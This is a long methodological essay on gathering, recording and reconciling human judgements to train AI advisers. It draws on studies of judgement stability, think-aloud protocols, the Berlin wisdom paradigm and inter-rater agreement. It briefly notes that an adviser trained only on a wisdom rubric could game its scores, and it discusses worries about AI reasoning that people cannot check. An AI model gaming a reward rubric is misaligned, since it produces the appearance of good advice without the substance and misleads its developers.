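A developer can also give a judge the same case again days later. If the verdict changes for no reason, the first verdict was weak evidence of what the judge thinks, and a model trained on it partly learns random variation.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". About a week later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. About half the ratings changed, and 14% switched sides. Just over half the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma.

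Those dilemmas are far from everyday decisions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a decision that an AI system might help with. They repeated the same six cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three uncontroversial cases and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six cases.

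A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, between 6% and 20% of their answers to a repeated case differed from their usual answer, with more changes on cases that involved more trade-offs. In all, 1,410 people took part, and those who left early or failed attention checks may have been less consistent, so the true rates could be higher.

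The kidney studies and the sacrifice study measure different things. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, independently in each session, will give different answers in any two sessions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A developer who asks only twice should therefore expect more reversals than the kidney figures seem to imply.

Many changes happen when the decision is close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, which scored each patient as a reward model scores each reply. People changed their answers more often when their scores for two patients were close. So if a judge tells the daughter to resign in three sessions out of five, the developer should record that 60%, not just the latest verdict. The judge is probably torn, and an adviser should learn that the case is close.

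Ordinary ratings of chatbots' replies are unstable too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings that the same person in the PRISM dataset had given to nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of the pairs compared, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

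The researchers examined 44 pairs of conflicting ratings of identical exchanges. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot. In one of the 14, somebody rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Since the researchers selected these pairs for their conflicts, the numbers don't show how common each kind is.

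Discarding the least consistent judges can change the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the judges rated harm 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether removing these judges leads to a better reward model. A developer who filters judges should compare the verdicts before and after, because the filter may remove an opinion as well as noise.

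Consistency also doesn't show that someone has understood the question. A judge who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" may apply that reading every time.

### Noise, learning and a changed mind

When a judge first tells the daughter to resign and later tells her to take leave, the change can have several causes. It is noise if nothing relevant has changed and the judge was tired or noticed the facts in a different order. It is learning if the judge has found out something, for instance that dementia at this stage often progresses slowly. A judge can also change their mind about values without learning any new facts, perhaps after deciding that the mother's wish not to be a burden should count for more.

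Noise seems to account for much of the change in the studies that examined it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong put their dilemmas to 241 of the same people a third time. They reasoned that a change made for good reasons should last, but the odds of switching sides were nearly five times as high for those who had already switched as for those who had not. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for 19% of the switches between the first two sessions. People don't always know why their judgements change, so reasons may explain a larger share of the switches, but probably not most of them.

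A third session helps only if the developer knows how often noise alone would make a change appear to last. Suppose a judge chooses between two verdicts at random, giving one with probability s each time and the other with probability 1 − s. When the first two answers differ, the second is equally likely to be either verdict. The third answer then matches the second with probability ½s + ½(1 − s), which is ½ whatever s is. Noise alone therefore makes half of all changes appear to last. If 80% of changes last across many cases, this kind of noise is not the whole explanation, but one judge changing once and keeping the new verdict is weak evidence of a real change.

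To measure the effect of research or extra thought, the developer needs a comparison group of judges who simply see the case again. Suppose 30% of judges switch sides after two hours of research, while 14% of the comparison group switch. The research then accounts for about 16 percentage points of the switching, not all 30.

Learning is the easiest cause of a changed judgement to check, because the judge can usually name the new fact. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbots' answers straight away and again when a related email arrived, about two days later on average. Of the trust ratings that changed, 32 fell and 8 rose. One participant had confidently repeated a chatbot's account of a workplace policy until a colleague explained that it was out of date.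 With so few people and mostly homework questions, the study can't show how often trust falls in general, but it suggests asking again once the person has had a chance to check the answer.

When a judge learns a new fact, the developer should add it to the case before training on the new verdict. Otherwise the model learns to recommend leave without the fact that justified it, and may give the same advice to someone whose mother's illness is progressing quickly.

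Some changes have little to do with facts or values. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a single annotator relabelled passages of three myths after several months. When the annotator changed a label in one of the myths, the new label was that of a neighbouring passage 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Similarly, a judge might waver between "take three months' leave" and "take six". The developer should count that as a small change rather than a reversal, and check whether the options are too alike.

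### When the later judgement deserves more weight

In the pilot of the Oxford project, accuracy on estimation questions was 59% for the quickest judgements and 79% for the slowest. On fact-checking, accuracy rose from 56% to 65%. But Evans found that squared error on fact-checking tended to increase with time, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. A developer can therefore trust people's slower judgements on such questions more, but not necessarily their higher confidence.

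Where there is no correct answer, it is harder to show that later judgements are better. Philosophers tend to favour considered judgements over first reactions. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how people filter their initial moral judgements, use those that remain to test principles, and then revise both judgements and principles until they fit together. By this standard, the later judgement in the daughter example deserves more weight if the judge has found and resolved a conflict between two of their own views, but not just because a week has passed. Even a careful process can preserve biases in the initial judgements, which may be culturally skewed, as the same paper acknowledges.

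Waiting can also shift judgements in a particular direction. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) cites research in which people who had to wait before deciding whether someone had broken a rule kept closer to its literal wording. One explanation is that the delay let them suppress an immediate moral response. That might be an improvement in a court. In the daughter's case, someone's first response might be that her mother shouldn't be left frightened and alone, and reasoning that response away wouldn't necessarily make their judgement wiser.

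Slower answers aren't more stable. In the larger kidney study, people took longer when they went against their usual choice on a controversial case. On one such case, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they did so and 9.1 when they didn't. Keswani and colleagues found a modest link between slower answers and less stability, even after allowing for how difficult each person found each case. These are differences of seconds, so we can learn little from them about the effect of two hours' research, but they do show that a long response time isn't proof of a settled view. Similarly, a 15-second delay in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment did not reduce the effects of order and wording.

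Judges may get tired over several sessions. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as time went on. They could have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices deserve more weight, or saving effort, in which case their earlier choices deserve more. The developer can't tell which from the choices alone, and so has to ask for reasons.

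When a person's choices and apparent decision rule were both unstable, one type of model trained on that person's choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often than it did for the most stable people. Its predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse with time.

Asking the person who lived through the decision to judge it raises a different difficulty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes assessing a course of events by how far the person still supports it given their later preferences, a standard it calls reflective endorsement. This guards against advice that is pleasant now and regretted later. But the result depends on the date chosen, and the decision may have shaped the preferences used to judge it. The daughter might be glad she resigned after five years of caring, but just as glad she stayed if she had spent those years at work. Her later view is valuable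 evidence about what each life is like, but it can't settle which she should choose.

A later judgement deserves more weight when the judge has used the time to find a relevant fact, correct a mistake or resolve a conflict between values, and can explain what changed. If the judge can't explain the change, the developer should treat the two judgements as equally good evidence and keep both. If the later judgement came at the end of a long session, or after news of a lucky or unlucky outcome, the earlier one may be better.

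To apply these rules, the developer needs a record of each stage. For one judge of the daughter's case, it might look like this:

| When | What the judge has done | Verdict and confidence | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Read the case once | Resign, 60% | First verdict |
| 20 minutes | Reread it and worked out a budget | Take leave, 65% | Her savings would cover six months without pay |
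| 2 hours | Read about early dementia and local care | Take leave and review it after four months, 80% | The mother's needs will grow, but probably not at once |
| 1 week later | Judged the case again with the facts in a different order | Take leave, 75% | No new reason |

The second verdict should replace the first as the training target, because the judge had overlooked a fact that was already in the case. The third verdict depends on outside research, so the findings of that research must also be added to the case. The fourth verdict is a check for noise, and its small drop in confidence is no reason to discard the earlier work.

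## Recording reasoning and discussion

The judge in the last example changed their answer from "resign" to "take leave" after working out a budget. The budget is a useful explanation for training only if it caused the change, and people often misjudge what caused their own decisions. Developers can ask judges to think aloud as they decide, or to write a rationale afterwards. They can also log what judges look up and revise, or interview them about decisions in their own lives.

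### When to trust what people report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report what they are attending to at the moment, because it is still in short-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. This would explain experiments in which people explaining their own behaviour were no more accurate than observers about what had influenced it.

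Their theory separates three levels of report. At Level 1, the judge says aloud words already in mind, such as "six months, no pay". At Level 2, the judge puts a non-verbal thought into words, such as a mental picture of the mother beside the cooker. At Level 3, the judge selects, explains or justifies thoughts, as in "I prefer leave because she can undo it". Only Level 3 requires thoughts the judge might not otherwise have had, so it can change the judgement.

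Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend telling people to concentrate on the task and voice their thoughts without explaining them. In the studies they reviewed, people who followed these instructions had the same sequence of thoughts as people who worked silently. People who had to explain their thoughts often performed differently, and mostly better. Ericsson and Simon suggest that explaining pushes people towards orderly strategies that are easy to communicate.

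A developer collecting good judgements might welcome that improvement, though a psychologist who wants to observe ordinary thinking would avoid it. The judge can think aloud first and explain afterwards, as long as the developer stores the two records separately.

The form of the question also matters. If the developer asks "Did you consider the mother's wishes?", a judge can say yes without having done so. A judge who mentions unprompted that the mother wants her daughter to keep the job gives much better evidence of having considered her wishes. Asking about one case immediately after the verdict is safer than asking "How do you usually decide these cases?", which requires the judge to build a general theory from scattered memories.

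A written rationale probably leaves things out, even when it is written soon after the decision. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who described their thinking during a decision reported more, and revealed more of the intermediate steps, than people who did so afterwards. Speaking during the decision still misses some thoughts because they pass too quickly to say aloud.

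According to *Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research*, computer logs are better for studying what information people acquire, and thinking aloud is better for studying how they use it or what they retrieve from memory. A log can show that a judge spent ten minutes on home-care prices, but not whether the prices affected the decision. Using both methods has a drawback, because people who searched on a computer tended to voice fewer evaluations, though practice with the computer may prevent this.

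Interviews about past decisions show how people dealt with real consequences. Knowable Magazine reports that the psychologist Judith Glück asks people to recount a difficult event and say what they would now do differently. Some describe a broken relationship and others a quarrel over an overhanging branch, so she finds their answers hard to compare. A developer could make the answers more comparable by interviewing only people who have cared for a parent, but the answers would still depend on old memories.

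### Thinking aloud with hundreds of people

Researchers have usually kept think-aloud studies small because someone has to transcribe and code every recording. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model turned each transcript into a graph of the steps the player considered, and a program checked the graph for impossible steps.

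Two of the researchers took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes each to code 50 attempts. At that rate, the 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in under two hours for $74. Its graphs matched the researchers' graphs less closely than the researchers' graphs matched each other, but closely enough to reveal patterns.

Players solved only 20% of the problems that required division, and 47% of those who failed had never tried dividing. The right option never occurred to them. If a judge tells the daughter to resign, the verdict alone won't show whether the judge also overlooked an option, such as unpaid leave, but a transcript could.

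Thinking aloud slowed players from an average of 117.7 seconds to 125.1. They also solved slightly fewer problems (49% against 53%), though that difference could be chance. The same problems were hard for both groups. An earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

The developer should expect to lose some data. Of the 6,400 attempts, the researchers excluded 1,240 in which players said nothing relevant, even though a voice detector had prompted anyone who went quiet. Cost is a smaller worry, because coding a two-hour recording would cost less than a dollar if the cost rose in proportion to length.

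Accuracy is harder to predict. Even for arithmetic, which has definite steps, the graphs could not represent remarks such as "There has to be some multiplication here." A judge discussing the daughter may return to the same worry five times in different words. Before relying on a model to code such recordings, the developer should have two people code a sample and compare the model's coding with each of theirs.

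### The Berlin wisdom paradigm

The test that Glück's group gave to people nominated as wise is the best-known method for scoring spoken reasoning about life problems. Staudinger, Smith and Baltes (1994), in *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge*, set out the procedure:

1. The participant practises thinking aloud by multiplying 24 by 36, naming 20 animals and recalling every turn on the way to the interview, then by planning a special dinner and a move to another city.
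2. The participant reads a case aloud and thinks aloud about it. In one, Joyce, a 60-year-old widow, has just opened a business when she hears that her son has been left with two small children. She could give up the business and live with him, or help to pay for childcare.
3. The interviewer says nothing unless the participant is silent for more than ten seconds. Participants may ask for missing facts. They get no answers, but the recording preserves their questions.
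4. The participant recalls the main steps of their thinking, then says which missing information mattered most and what advice they would give.
5. A typist transcribes the recording word for word and marks the pauses.
6. Trained raters score the transcript from 1 to 7 on five criteria. Each rater learns only one criterion, so that a good impression on one doesn't raise the scores on the others.

The third step is especially useful for an AI adviser because it shows which questions a thoughtful person would ask. For Joyce, the manual suggests asking whether her son requested help or she only feels she should offer it. A judge could ask the same about the daughter and her mother.

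Applied to the daughter, the five criteria would look for the following:

- Factual knowledge, such as how dementia changes family relationships.
- Procedural knowledge, meaning ways to handle the decision, such as setting a date to review it.
- Lifespan contextualism, which is attention to the stage of life and the circumstances people are in. At 54, she may find it hard to return to her career.
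- Value relativism, which is respect for different priorities without treating every value as optional.
- Recognising and managing uncertainty, by making a plan that still works if the illness progresses quickly.

Raters train by discussing an ideal answer to the case, then score each transcript against that ideal and not against other transcripts. They also learn to ignore length and the untidiness of spontaneous speech. Training for all five criteria takes six to seven days.

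The scores are fairly reliable. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, report correlations of 0.65 to 0.94 between adults' scores 12 months apart. Agreement between raters can be more modest. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* used two raters for each criterion and reports their consistency as Cronbach's alpha, on which 1 is perfect. Alpha was above 0.60 for every criterion and above 0.70 overall. Scores on the five criteria also correlate with one another at roughly 0.50 to 0.77, so a developer shouldn't treat them as independent measurements.

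It is less clear what the scores measure. They don't seem to measure only intelligence. Baltes and Staudinger describe a study that tried 33 measures of intelligence, personality and thinking style as predictors of wisdom scores. The ten useful ones together predicted 40% of the variation, and no single one predicted more than 18%. But Glück points out that someone may respond more wisely to an invented case than they act in life. The sociologist Monika Ardelt objects that the criteria leave out emotional skills such as compassion. A participant could discuss Joyce's options expertly without caring what happens to her. Baltes and Staudinger themselves considered adding a criterion for concern with people's well-being.

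The method is therefore a good way to find judges who think broadly, and its transcripts would make rich training data. But if its scores were the only reward used to train an adviser, the adviser could game them as easily as those of any other rubric.

### How people combine the facts

A developer might hope to recover a judge's reasoning from enough verdicts, without recording any reasons. The simplest models assume that people add up weighted facts:

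score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a fact, such as a patient's number of children, and each w is the weight a person gives it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues checked this assumption by interviewing 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Participants said which facts mattered, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices.

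Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated facts in ways that a weighted sum can't represent. One thought that losing a parent would cause enormous suffering whether a patient had one child or two, and so considered only whether the patient had any children. In a weighted sum, if one child adds 3 points, two must add 6. Two other participants thought that children mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was, so the weight of one fact depended on another. Several participants ignored small differences and based their decision on the most important remaining fact.

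Participants also rated how well five general strategies described their thinking. Many reported assigning weights, but they could say only which facts counted more, not by how much. Their comments on particular pairs revealed more than these general descriptions, as Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict.

Four of the 20 changed their minds while talking about whether a fact was relevant. One said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six said they were unsure about their decisions, and some of them wanted more information.

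The same patterns could easily arise in the daughter's case. A judge may care whether her savings will cover six months of leave, but not about any savings beyond that. A large reward model isn't limited to weighted sums and could learn this threshold from many verdicts, but the judge can state it in one sentence. However, the interviews may have prompted some of the reasoning that participants gave, and Keswani and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on people's explanations would predict their choices better.

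### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can agree with people's verdicts but give different reasons for them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people with seven language models on 500 short moral scenarios. Three people judged each scenario. For many of the scenarios, both people and models also selected the grounds for their verdict from a list that included harm, promise-keeping and respect.

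The three strongest models matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time. To compare the grounds, the researchers used Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of grounds that two judges share by the number that either selected:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one judge selects harm and promise-keeping, and another selects harm and respect, they share one of the three grounds selected, so the overlap is 0.33. The average overlap between people and models was 0.35 for everyday wrongdoing and 0.24 for excuses for not doing a duty.

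The overlap between people was also low, at 0.42 and 0.27, so most of the mismatch would exist with no model involved. The better evidence against the models is that they differed from people in a consistent direction. In one scenario, a driver refuses to pay a toll "because I stole this car". Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), and the strongest models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). The models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did.

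Differences in reasoning matter when the facts change. Suppose two judges tell the daughter not to resign, one because her mother wants her to keep her job and the other to protect her income. If the mother then asks her to come home, the first judge may reverse the verdict, but the second probably won't. A model trained only on "don't resign" can't learn which change in the facts should change its advice.

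All the human judgements in the study came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background. The researchers didn't train a model, so they haven't shown that training on rationales would bring a model's reasons closer to people's. They also caution that the reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its answer.

### Delaney's objection, and invented reasons

Some people doubt that wisdom comes from reasoning that anyone could record. In *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, his entry in the 2024 competition, Oscar Delaney defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics intuitively. On this view, an experienced person quickly knows what to think about a new case and can easily share the conclusion, but often can't justify it, so others have to take it on trust.

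Delaney thinks that would be dangerous with an AI whose aims people can't yet verify. He would rather have a "Peter Singer AI", which works out the implications of common moral intuitions in steps people can check, than a "Dalai Lama AI", full of insights nobody can trace. People would supply the intuitions and make the final moral judgement.

David Manley, a philosopher who helped to judge the competition, shares the worry but disagrees with the definition. In comments published by AI Impacts, he argues that clear, checkable reasoning is a crucial part of wisdom. For example, following an inherited custom is wise when a person understands why the custom deserves trust, but can be foolish when they merely copy it. On this view, a developer can aim for both wisdom and checkable reasoning.

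Delaney raises a harder problem for his own proposal, which is that people often invent reasons for their intuitions after the fact. If the daughter's judges do this, a model trained on their "careful reasoning" may learn to write convincing justifications for conclusions reached in some other way.

If the developer wants to know what caused a verdict, a reason the judge invented afterwards is useless as evidence. It can still be a sound argument, though. A reviewer can check a claim like "Her savings would cover six months without pay" against the case, whatever first led the judge to the verdict. The greater danger is that judges who have already decided will look only for reasons that support their verdict. The developer should therefore ask every judge for the best reason against their own verdict. It should also let judges answer "I can't say why" when they don't know why they reached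 it.

The developer can also test whether a stated reason affects the verdict. If a judge recommends that the daughter take leave because she can afford it, the developer can later include a version in which she has no savings among the judge's other cases. If the judge still recommends leave without explaining how the daughter would manage, the judge was probably relying on something else.

Developers need not discard intuitive verdicts, though Delaney is right that an adviser should give the daughter reasons she can check. He mentions doctors who know that a patient is in danger without knowing how they know. A dementia nurse may sense in the same way that the mother isn't safe. The developer can record that verdict as unexplained and ask the nurse for a probability that later events can test. If such forecasts prove accurate, they deserve weight even without an argument.

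### Discussion between judges

Other people can point out considerations that a judge has missed. Baltes and Staudinger describe an experiment in which some participants talked over a life problem with someone close to them before answering alone. When they also had time to reflect on the conversation, their wisdom scores rose by almost one standard deviation, a large effect. Participants who only imagined a conversation with a person of their choice improved too. Imagining a conversation seems to broaden one's own thinking, even if it may not reveal what the other person really thinks, and asking a judge to do it takes almost no effort.

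One option for developers is an open discussion, where judges can correct a misreading within seconds and press each other on weak points. But a confident first speaker may sway the rest, and a former carer may hesitate to contradict a doctor.

In the Delphi method, each judge answers privately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the judges revise their answers over several rounds. The Berlin researchers used a similar process to choose which public figures to study as examples of wisdom. Anonymity reduces the influence of status, but judges may still adopt the majority view just because most judges hold it. A coordinator can limit this by sending only the reasons in the first round, without saying how many judges took each side.

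The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, is an AI mediator. Participants write their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings to select one. Participants then criticise the selected statement, and the system revises it. In the researchers' experiments, participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators.

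The participants' criticisms may be more valuable as training data than the final statement, because twenty judges could all endorse "she should support her mother without sacrificing her own future" and still disagree about whether she should resign. The developer would also be training an adviser on views that another AI had helped to shape, so it should store the original opinions and every draft.

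#### Disagreements that discussion can settle

Whether discussion helps depends on why judges disagree. Suppose most of them tell the daughter to take her six months' leave now. One judge objects that the mother's doctor expects the mother to manage at home for about a year with daily visits, so the leave would run out before she needed it most. Every judge can check this against the case, and many would probably change their advice. Discussion can resolve disagreements like this one, which rest on an oversight or a faulty inference.

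Two judges may disagree because one trusts the brother's promise and the other doesn't. Discussion can't establish how reliable he is, but giving both judges two versions of the case, one stating that he will keep his promise and one stating that he won't, will show whether this explains their disagreement.

Some disagreements will remain even when all the judges accept the same facts and understand each other's views. One judge may believe that a daughter should be with a frightened parent whatever she has to give up, and another may disagree. The developer shouldn't keep them talking until somebody gives in, because the adviser would then learn to treat a tired judge's concession as moral agreement. It helps to ask each judge what would change their mind, because the developer can investigate any fact they name. A judge who says that nothing would is probably relying on a principle.

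#### Why private verdicts come first

Before any discussion, each judge should record a verdict, a confidence level and reasons in private. Afterwards, nobody can reconstruct what the judges would have said independently, and twenty similar verdicts may really reflect one persuasive speaker. If discussion leaves every pair of judges' verdicts with a correlation of ρ, n judges give about as precise an estimate of the wider split of opinion as this number of independent ones:

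effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 judges and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent opinions is 20/6.7, or about three. The discussion may have improved the advice, but the developer can no longer treat the result as 20 separate opinions.

Judges may stick to their first verdict, as with the staged timers, but keeping it private should help because nobody has to back down in public. A few groups can skip this step for comparison.

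### A sample record

The record below continues the example of the judge who first told the daughter to resign. It separates the judge's words from what a model or reviewer added later, so that someone who doubts the coding can check the original words.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Full version, with the facts in their second order |
| Judge | Member of the public, retired teacher, no experience of caring for a parent, no financial interest in care |
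| Earlier verdicts | Resign (60%), then take leave (65%), then take leave and review it after four months (80%) |
| Private verdict before discussion | Take leave, 75% |
| Extract from the think-aloud transcript | "Six months, no pay… she's got a year saved, so that's half of it gone" |
| Options mentioned without prompting | Resigning, taking leave now, carrying on as before |
| Questions the judge asked | Could she split the leave? How often has her brother let her down? |
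| Log of searches | Progress of early dementia, local home-care prices |
| Reasons for the verdict | She can afford it, and she can go back to her job |
| Best reason against it | Her mother doesn't want her to put her work at risk |
| What would change the verdict | The firm withdrawing its offer of leave |
| Grounds, coded by a model and checked by a reviewer | Duty to a parent, keeping options open, financial security |
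| Discussion | One Delphi round with four anonymous rationales and no count of verdicts |
| Verdict after discussion | Keep working, arrange daily visits and save the leave for later, 65% |
| What caused the change | Another judge's point that the leave would run out too early |
| Type of change | Oversight corrected, using facts already in the case |
| Disagreement that remains | One judge in the group believes the daughter should be with her mother now, whatever it costs her |
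| Consent | Training and testing allowed, publication of the recording refused |

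## Measuring disagreement and finding its causes

Suppose the developer now has records like this one from all twenty judges, for the daughter's case and many others, and the verdicts often conflict. How the developer should respond depends on the cause. If a judge misread the case, the developer should correct the verdict. If two judges disagree about what children owe their parents, the adviser may need to learn both views. So the developer has to measure how much the judges disagree, and then find out why.

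### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. Two judges who chose between two verdicts by tossing coins would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement on luck the judges achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

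Suppose two judges read 100 cases in which someone is considering giving up a job to care for a relative. Both say yes in 40 cases and both say no in 30. Only the first judge says yes in 20 cases, and only the second says yes in 10. They agree on 70 of the 100 cases, so observed agreement is 0.70. The first judge says yes 60% of the time and the second 50%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say yes in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the cases and both would say no in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

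Kappa corrects for the agreement expected if each judge answered at random but said yes as often as they do now. When one answer is very common, this chance agreement is high, and kappa can be low even though the judges rarely differ. For example, Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but 65% agreement was expected by chance, so kappa (in a version for more than two judges) was only about 0.43.

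Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges and with missing answers. The developer can also decide how much each difference counts, so that a difference between ratings of 4 and 5 matters less than one between 1 and 5. Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two answers drawn at random from all the judges' answers. For the 100 cases above, alpha is also about 0.40.

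Alpha pools the answers, so it treats the judges as interchangeable and counts any difference in strictness as disagreement. Suppose one judge rates every reply 4 out of 5 and another rates every reply 2, so they never match. Kappa is 0, because judges with these habits could never match by chance either. Alpha is close to −1, because two ratings drawn from the pool would match about half the time.

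The intraclass correlation is for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between judges + remaining variance)

If these three variances are 3, 2 and 5, the correlation is 3/10, or 0.30. This version assumes that the steps on the scale are equal and that the judges are a random sample of those the developer could have hired. The result also depends on which replies the judges rate. If the replies are more alike and the variance between them falls from 3 to 1, the correlation drops to 0.13, even though the judges are just as careful.

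### Why a low value doesn't reveal the cause

Accidental errors and real differences of opinion can produce the same kappa. Suppose two judges hold identical views and would say yes to half the cases, but each gives the wrong answer by accident 18% of the time. They will agree on about 70% of cases, which gives a kappa of about 0.40. Two judges who never make a mistake but hold opposite views on 30% of the cases can also have a kappa of about 0.40.

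Asking the same judges more than one question helps to find the cause of a disagreement. The three people who judged Shafiei and colleagues' 100 dilemmas had a kappa of 0.92 on which option would be better for the person described, but 0.71 on whether that person's role was good, bad or neutral. Since the judges and dilemmas were the same, the gap probably comes from the questions, the second of which leaves more room for moral judgement. If the daughter's judges agree about which choice would be better for her but not about what she should do, they have probably understood the case and differ over something else, such as how much her interests should count against her mother's.

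### Five causes and a test for each

To find the cause, the developer can change one thing at a time and see whether the verdicts move closer together.

| Cause | Example from the daughter's case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | A judge reads "six months' unpaid leave" as six months' notice | Some weeks later, mix the judge's own verdict and reasons with other people's and ask which make sense |
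| Unclear instructions | One judge thinks that taking unpaid leave counts as giving up the job, and another doesn't | Reword the question for half the judges |
| Missing facts | One judge of the thin version imagines a brother nearby, and another imagines an only child | Give half the judges the full version |
| Different beliefs about consequences | One judge expects the mother to need constant care within months, and another within years | Ask for probabilities, then for a verdict on the assumption that she can live at home for two more years |
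| Different values | One judge thinks a frightened parent's need for company outweighs a career, and another doesn't | Check whether the verdicts still differ when the judges accept the same facts and forecasts, and whether each judge takes the same side in similar cases |

The developer should check for careless mistakes first, because a judge who misread the case can seem to have unusual values. Discussion can also reveal these mistakes, but it may change the views the developer is trying to measure.

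The test for values has two parts because "different values" could otherwise be used to label any disagreement that the other tests don't explain. A judge who puts the frightened parent first in the daughter's case should tend to put the parent first when a son asks whether to take a job abroad. If the judge doesn't, something other than values may have produced the verdict in the daughter's case.

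One case is rarely enough for these tests. If 20 judges see each version and opinion is evenly divided, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' shares choosing a given option is about 16 percentage points. Adding facts to the case could change the answers of a tenth of the judges, and the developer couldn't distinguish that shift from chance. Running the same comparison on several dozen cases would reveal the shift.

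When judges compare replies, they may also disagree about things that have little to do with the advice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets where several people compared the same pairs of language model replies. Agreement was low, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 when larger differences were given more weight. Judges preferred different replies in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

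The researchers read samples of these pairs and coded the likely causes, often more than one for each. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, and formatting to 20% and 32%. An unclear request contributed to about a fifth in both. The researchers inferred these causes without asking the judges, and they agreed only moderately with one another on the codes (kappa just under 0.6). Still, the finding suggests that the developer should show two judges replies of similar length and layout before concluding that they disagree about the daughter's duty.

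### Separating slips from real differences

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, looked for labelling mistakes by asking people to review their own reasons. Four people read 500 pairs of statements and said whether the second statement followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, all four read the 1,933 labels with their reasons, without names and including their own, and said whether each reason made sense.

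People stood by 89% of their own reasons. Removing the labels that their annotators no longer supported raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the labels that at least two of the other three people accepted raised it to 0.69. Even then, the average item had 1.28 different labels, so some disagreement remained after people had reviewed their own labels and each other's.

In one item, the first statement was that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that inserts can cost as much as $5. One person called this a contradiction, because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5". That person later rejected the reason, since a minimum price doesn't limit the maximum, but two of the others accepted it, so a judgement that one person makes by mistake can still be another's considered view.

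The rise to 0.50 is therefore better evidence about slips than the rise to 0.69. Discarding whatever most people reject will nearly always increase agreement, but it can also remove a sincere minority view. Even people's reviews of their own answers may overstate the number of slips, because they read everyone's reasons during the review and some may have changed their minds. The questions were about language and logic, so slips may be more or less common in moral verdicts.

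Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data to find out where the disagreement came from. In their model, the chance that a person accepts a reason depends on the item, who wrote the reason, who is reviewing it, and the pairing of writer and reviewer:

log-odds of acceptance = average + item + writer + reviewer + pairing

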